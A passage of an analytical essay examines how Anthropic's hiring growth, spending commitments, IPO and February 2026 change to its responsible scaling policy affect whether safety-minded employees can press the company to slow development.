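This hypothetical company has four times as many safety-minded employees as before, so an open letter could attract many more signatures. But those employees would now lose a vote they used to win, and a newcomer worried about safety would meet few colleagues who felt the same. The original employees' views have little effect on the final percentage because they make up less than a tenth of the larger company. To keep a majority who put safety first, nearly half of the company's recruits would have had to do so.

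The figure for the whole staff can be misleading, though. In August 2026 Anthropic was advertising more than 500 jobs, including about 90 in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering, according to *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026). Hiring salespeople who have never thought about extinction does not weaken the leverage of the people who train models. The mix of views on the training teams matters far more, and no public survey measures it.

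Dilution also cannot explain why the leaders' own position changed. All seven founders were still at Anthropic when it listed. Yet Zarkesh's letter, as 新智元 summarises it, describes three stages in the company's thinking:

1. Staff seriously debated whether Anthropic should do research that made models more capable at all.
2. The company decided to stay close to the frontier but never push it forward.
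3. It came to accept recursive self-improvement, and even to treat it as a goal worth racing towards.

Zarkesh joined in October 2024, so he presumably learned about the early debates from colleagues. Each step could also have been a reasonable response to events. A company that trained only weaker models would have learned less about the dangers of strong ones, and rivals were advancing anyway. But if the company concludes from every change in the facts that it should go faster, employees have good reason to ask what evidence would convince it to slow down.

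### Commitments to suppliers and investors

Anthropic's spending commitments make caution more expensive. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company had committed to spend about $900 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026. A long pause would leave the company paying for chips it was not using to train better models, although it could still use them to serve customers.

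Anthropic also expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a simultaneous private sale of shares, which would cover the first year's commitments without any revenue. The company can therefore afford a short pause more easily than before, but it has made promises that depend on many years of growth.

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to put growth first. Lichtenberg quotes the company's warning that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote, and Zinner explains that the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the law also lets its directors put safety ahead of profit.

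The stock market can still influence the company through its staff. If the share price falls by half, so does the value of an engineer's unvested shares, and a rival's offer looks better. Managers who want to keep their employees then have a reason to care about the price, whatever voting rights outside investors have. Employee pressure may therefore expose the company to the same demand for growth that its voting structure keeps out.

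Mowshowitz thinks the listing has already affected how Anthropic presents itself. He complains that its filing mentions existential risk only briefly, treats AI alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and understates the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Lawyers write such documents to attract investors and avoid lawsuits, so the wording is weak evidence of what the founders believe. But it matters to new recruits, who may read it as a description of the company they are joining.

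### The end of the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise to pause in its responsible scaling policy with a weaker commitment. The new policy separated the measures Anthropic would take whatever its rivals did from those it thought the whole industry should adopt.

Speaking to TIME magazine, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, relied on the race argument to defend the change. Anthropic also gave as reasons that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had done less to regulate AI than the company had hoped. It added that some of the strongest safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by a hostile state, were probably beyond any single company.

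Each reason describes a real difficulty, but only the race argument explains why Anthropic should continue anyway. A cautious company could treat unclear test results as a reason to stop. And if a company could not build a safeguard alone, the original policy implied that it should not yet train the model that needed it.

The new policy added promises to publish detailed risk reports every few months, set public safety goals and let outsiders review some of the reports. Anthropic also said it would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. But because this depends on the leaders' own judgment, they can avoid a delay by concluding that a rival is close behind.

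Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft of the policy. He told TIME that the change suggested that methods for measuring and reducing risk were not keeping up with AI's abilities. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

After dropping the promise, Anthropic still paused some training that summer and delayed pre-training for a recent model. A defender could fairly say that the company's actions matter more than its 2023 promise.

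The promise still mattered to employee pressure because it let a researcher who thought the safeguards were inadequate tell managers that they were breaking a public commitment. Under the new policy, the researcher has to persuade them that stopping is a good idea.

### "Not a safe AI company"

Outside criticism of Anthropic grew as the listing approached. On 18 November 2026, the day Anthropic set its share price, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers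 counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

Nolan describes the wider dispute as an acrimonious split between Anthropic and the safety movement that helped create it. The split could hurt the company in a way that ordinary bad publicity would not, because so many of its early staff came from the movement. If respected researchers tell their students that Anthropic is unsafe, it may lose recruits it used to attract easily.

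The charge that Anthropic is inconsistent is hard to dismiss. The company has said that uncontrolled self-improvement could be disastrous, yet it is trying to automate its own research. It defends this by pointing to the race with other developers, and it calls for everyone to slow down together. That position is coherent, but it lets Anthropic keep racing until there is an agreement.

Amodei has also defended Anthropic's record. 新智元 reports that his second essay on pacing, at more than 4,000 words, lists sacrifices the company has made for safety and proposes a framework for regulation. The essay disappointed Zarkesh because it said so little about OpenAI's work, with just one sentence praising a new OpenAI method for measuring models' abilities. He thought rivals were finally taking the risks seriously and the companies should be cooperating.

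The statement has weaknesses. "Safe" could mean that Anthropic takes more precautions than other companies, or that its work poses an acceptable risk, and someone might accept the first claim but reject the second. The signers ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagreed about what Anthropic should do instead. An employee who read the statement would learn that many people distrusted the company, but not which decision to oppose.

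The statement had no obvious effect on investors. Anthropic had told them to expect a price of $70 to $78 a share, and it sold at $83. Canelakes reports that the price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had fallen to $87.64 by 23 November, still above the listing price. Investors may have ignored the statement, or they may have thought a company accused of racing was likely to win.

### Did staff resist, accept or want the changes?

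Some employees wanted the February change. Holden Karnofsky, who once ran the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and has long worked to reduce risks from AI, helped develop the new policy and defended it in public. He argued, among other things, that a rigid promise to stop can tempt a company to distort its risk assessments to avoid stopping. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a typical employee. But his support shows that not all safety-minded people thought the old promise was worth keeping.

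Employees put up little visible resistance. None is known to have resigned publicly over the change when Anthropic announced it, and staff published no open letter asking the company to restore the promise. Mrinank Sharma had resigned before the change, and Coxon joined after it. Zarkesh objected to how the company kept relaxing its limits, but he published his letter after he had left.

Most of the staff seem to have accepted the change, though their reasons are unclear from their silence. The race argument may have persuaded some, and others may have objected privately. Anthropic's tender offer that month gave employees a financial reason to avoid a public dispute, though there is no evidence that it affected anyone's response. As at OpenAI in November 2023, the timing makes it hard to tell conviction from self-interest.

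The end of the lock-up may help show whether employees stayed quiet mainly because they agreed with their leaders or because of money. Selling their shares should not change what they say if they agreed, but if money kept them quiet, objections and resignations should increase after the 2026 results and again around May 2027, especially among early employees with large vested holdings. Anthropic could make this pattern harder to see by granting more shares to the people it most fears losing, who would then have several more years of vesting to lose.
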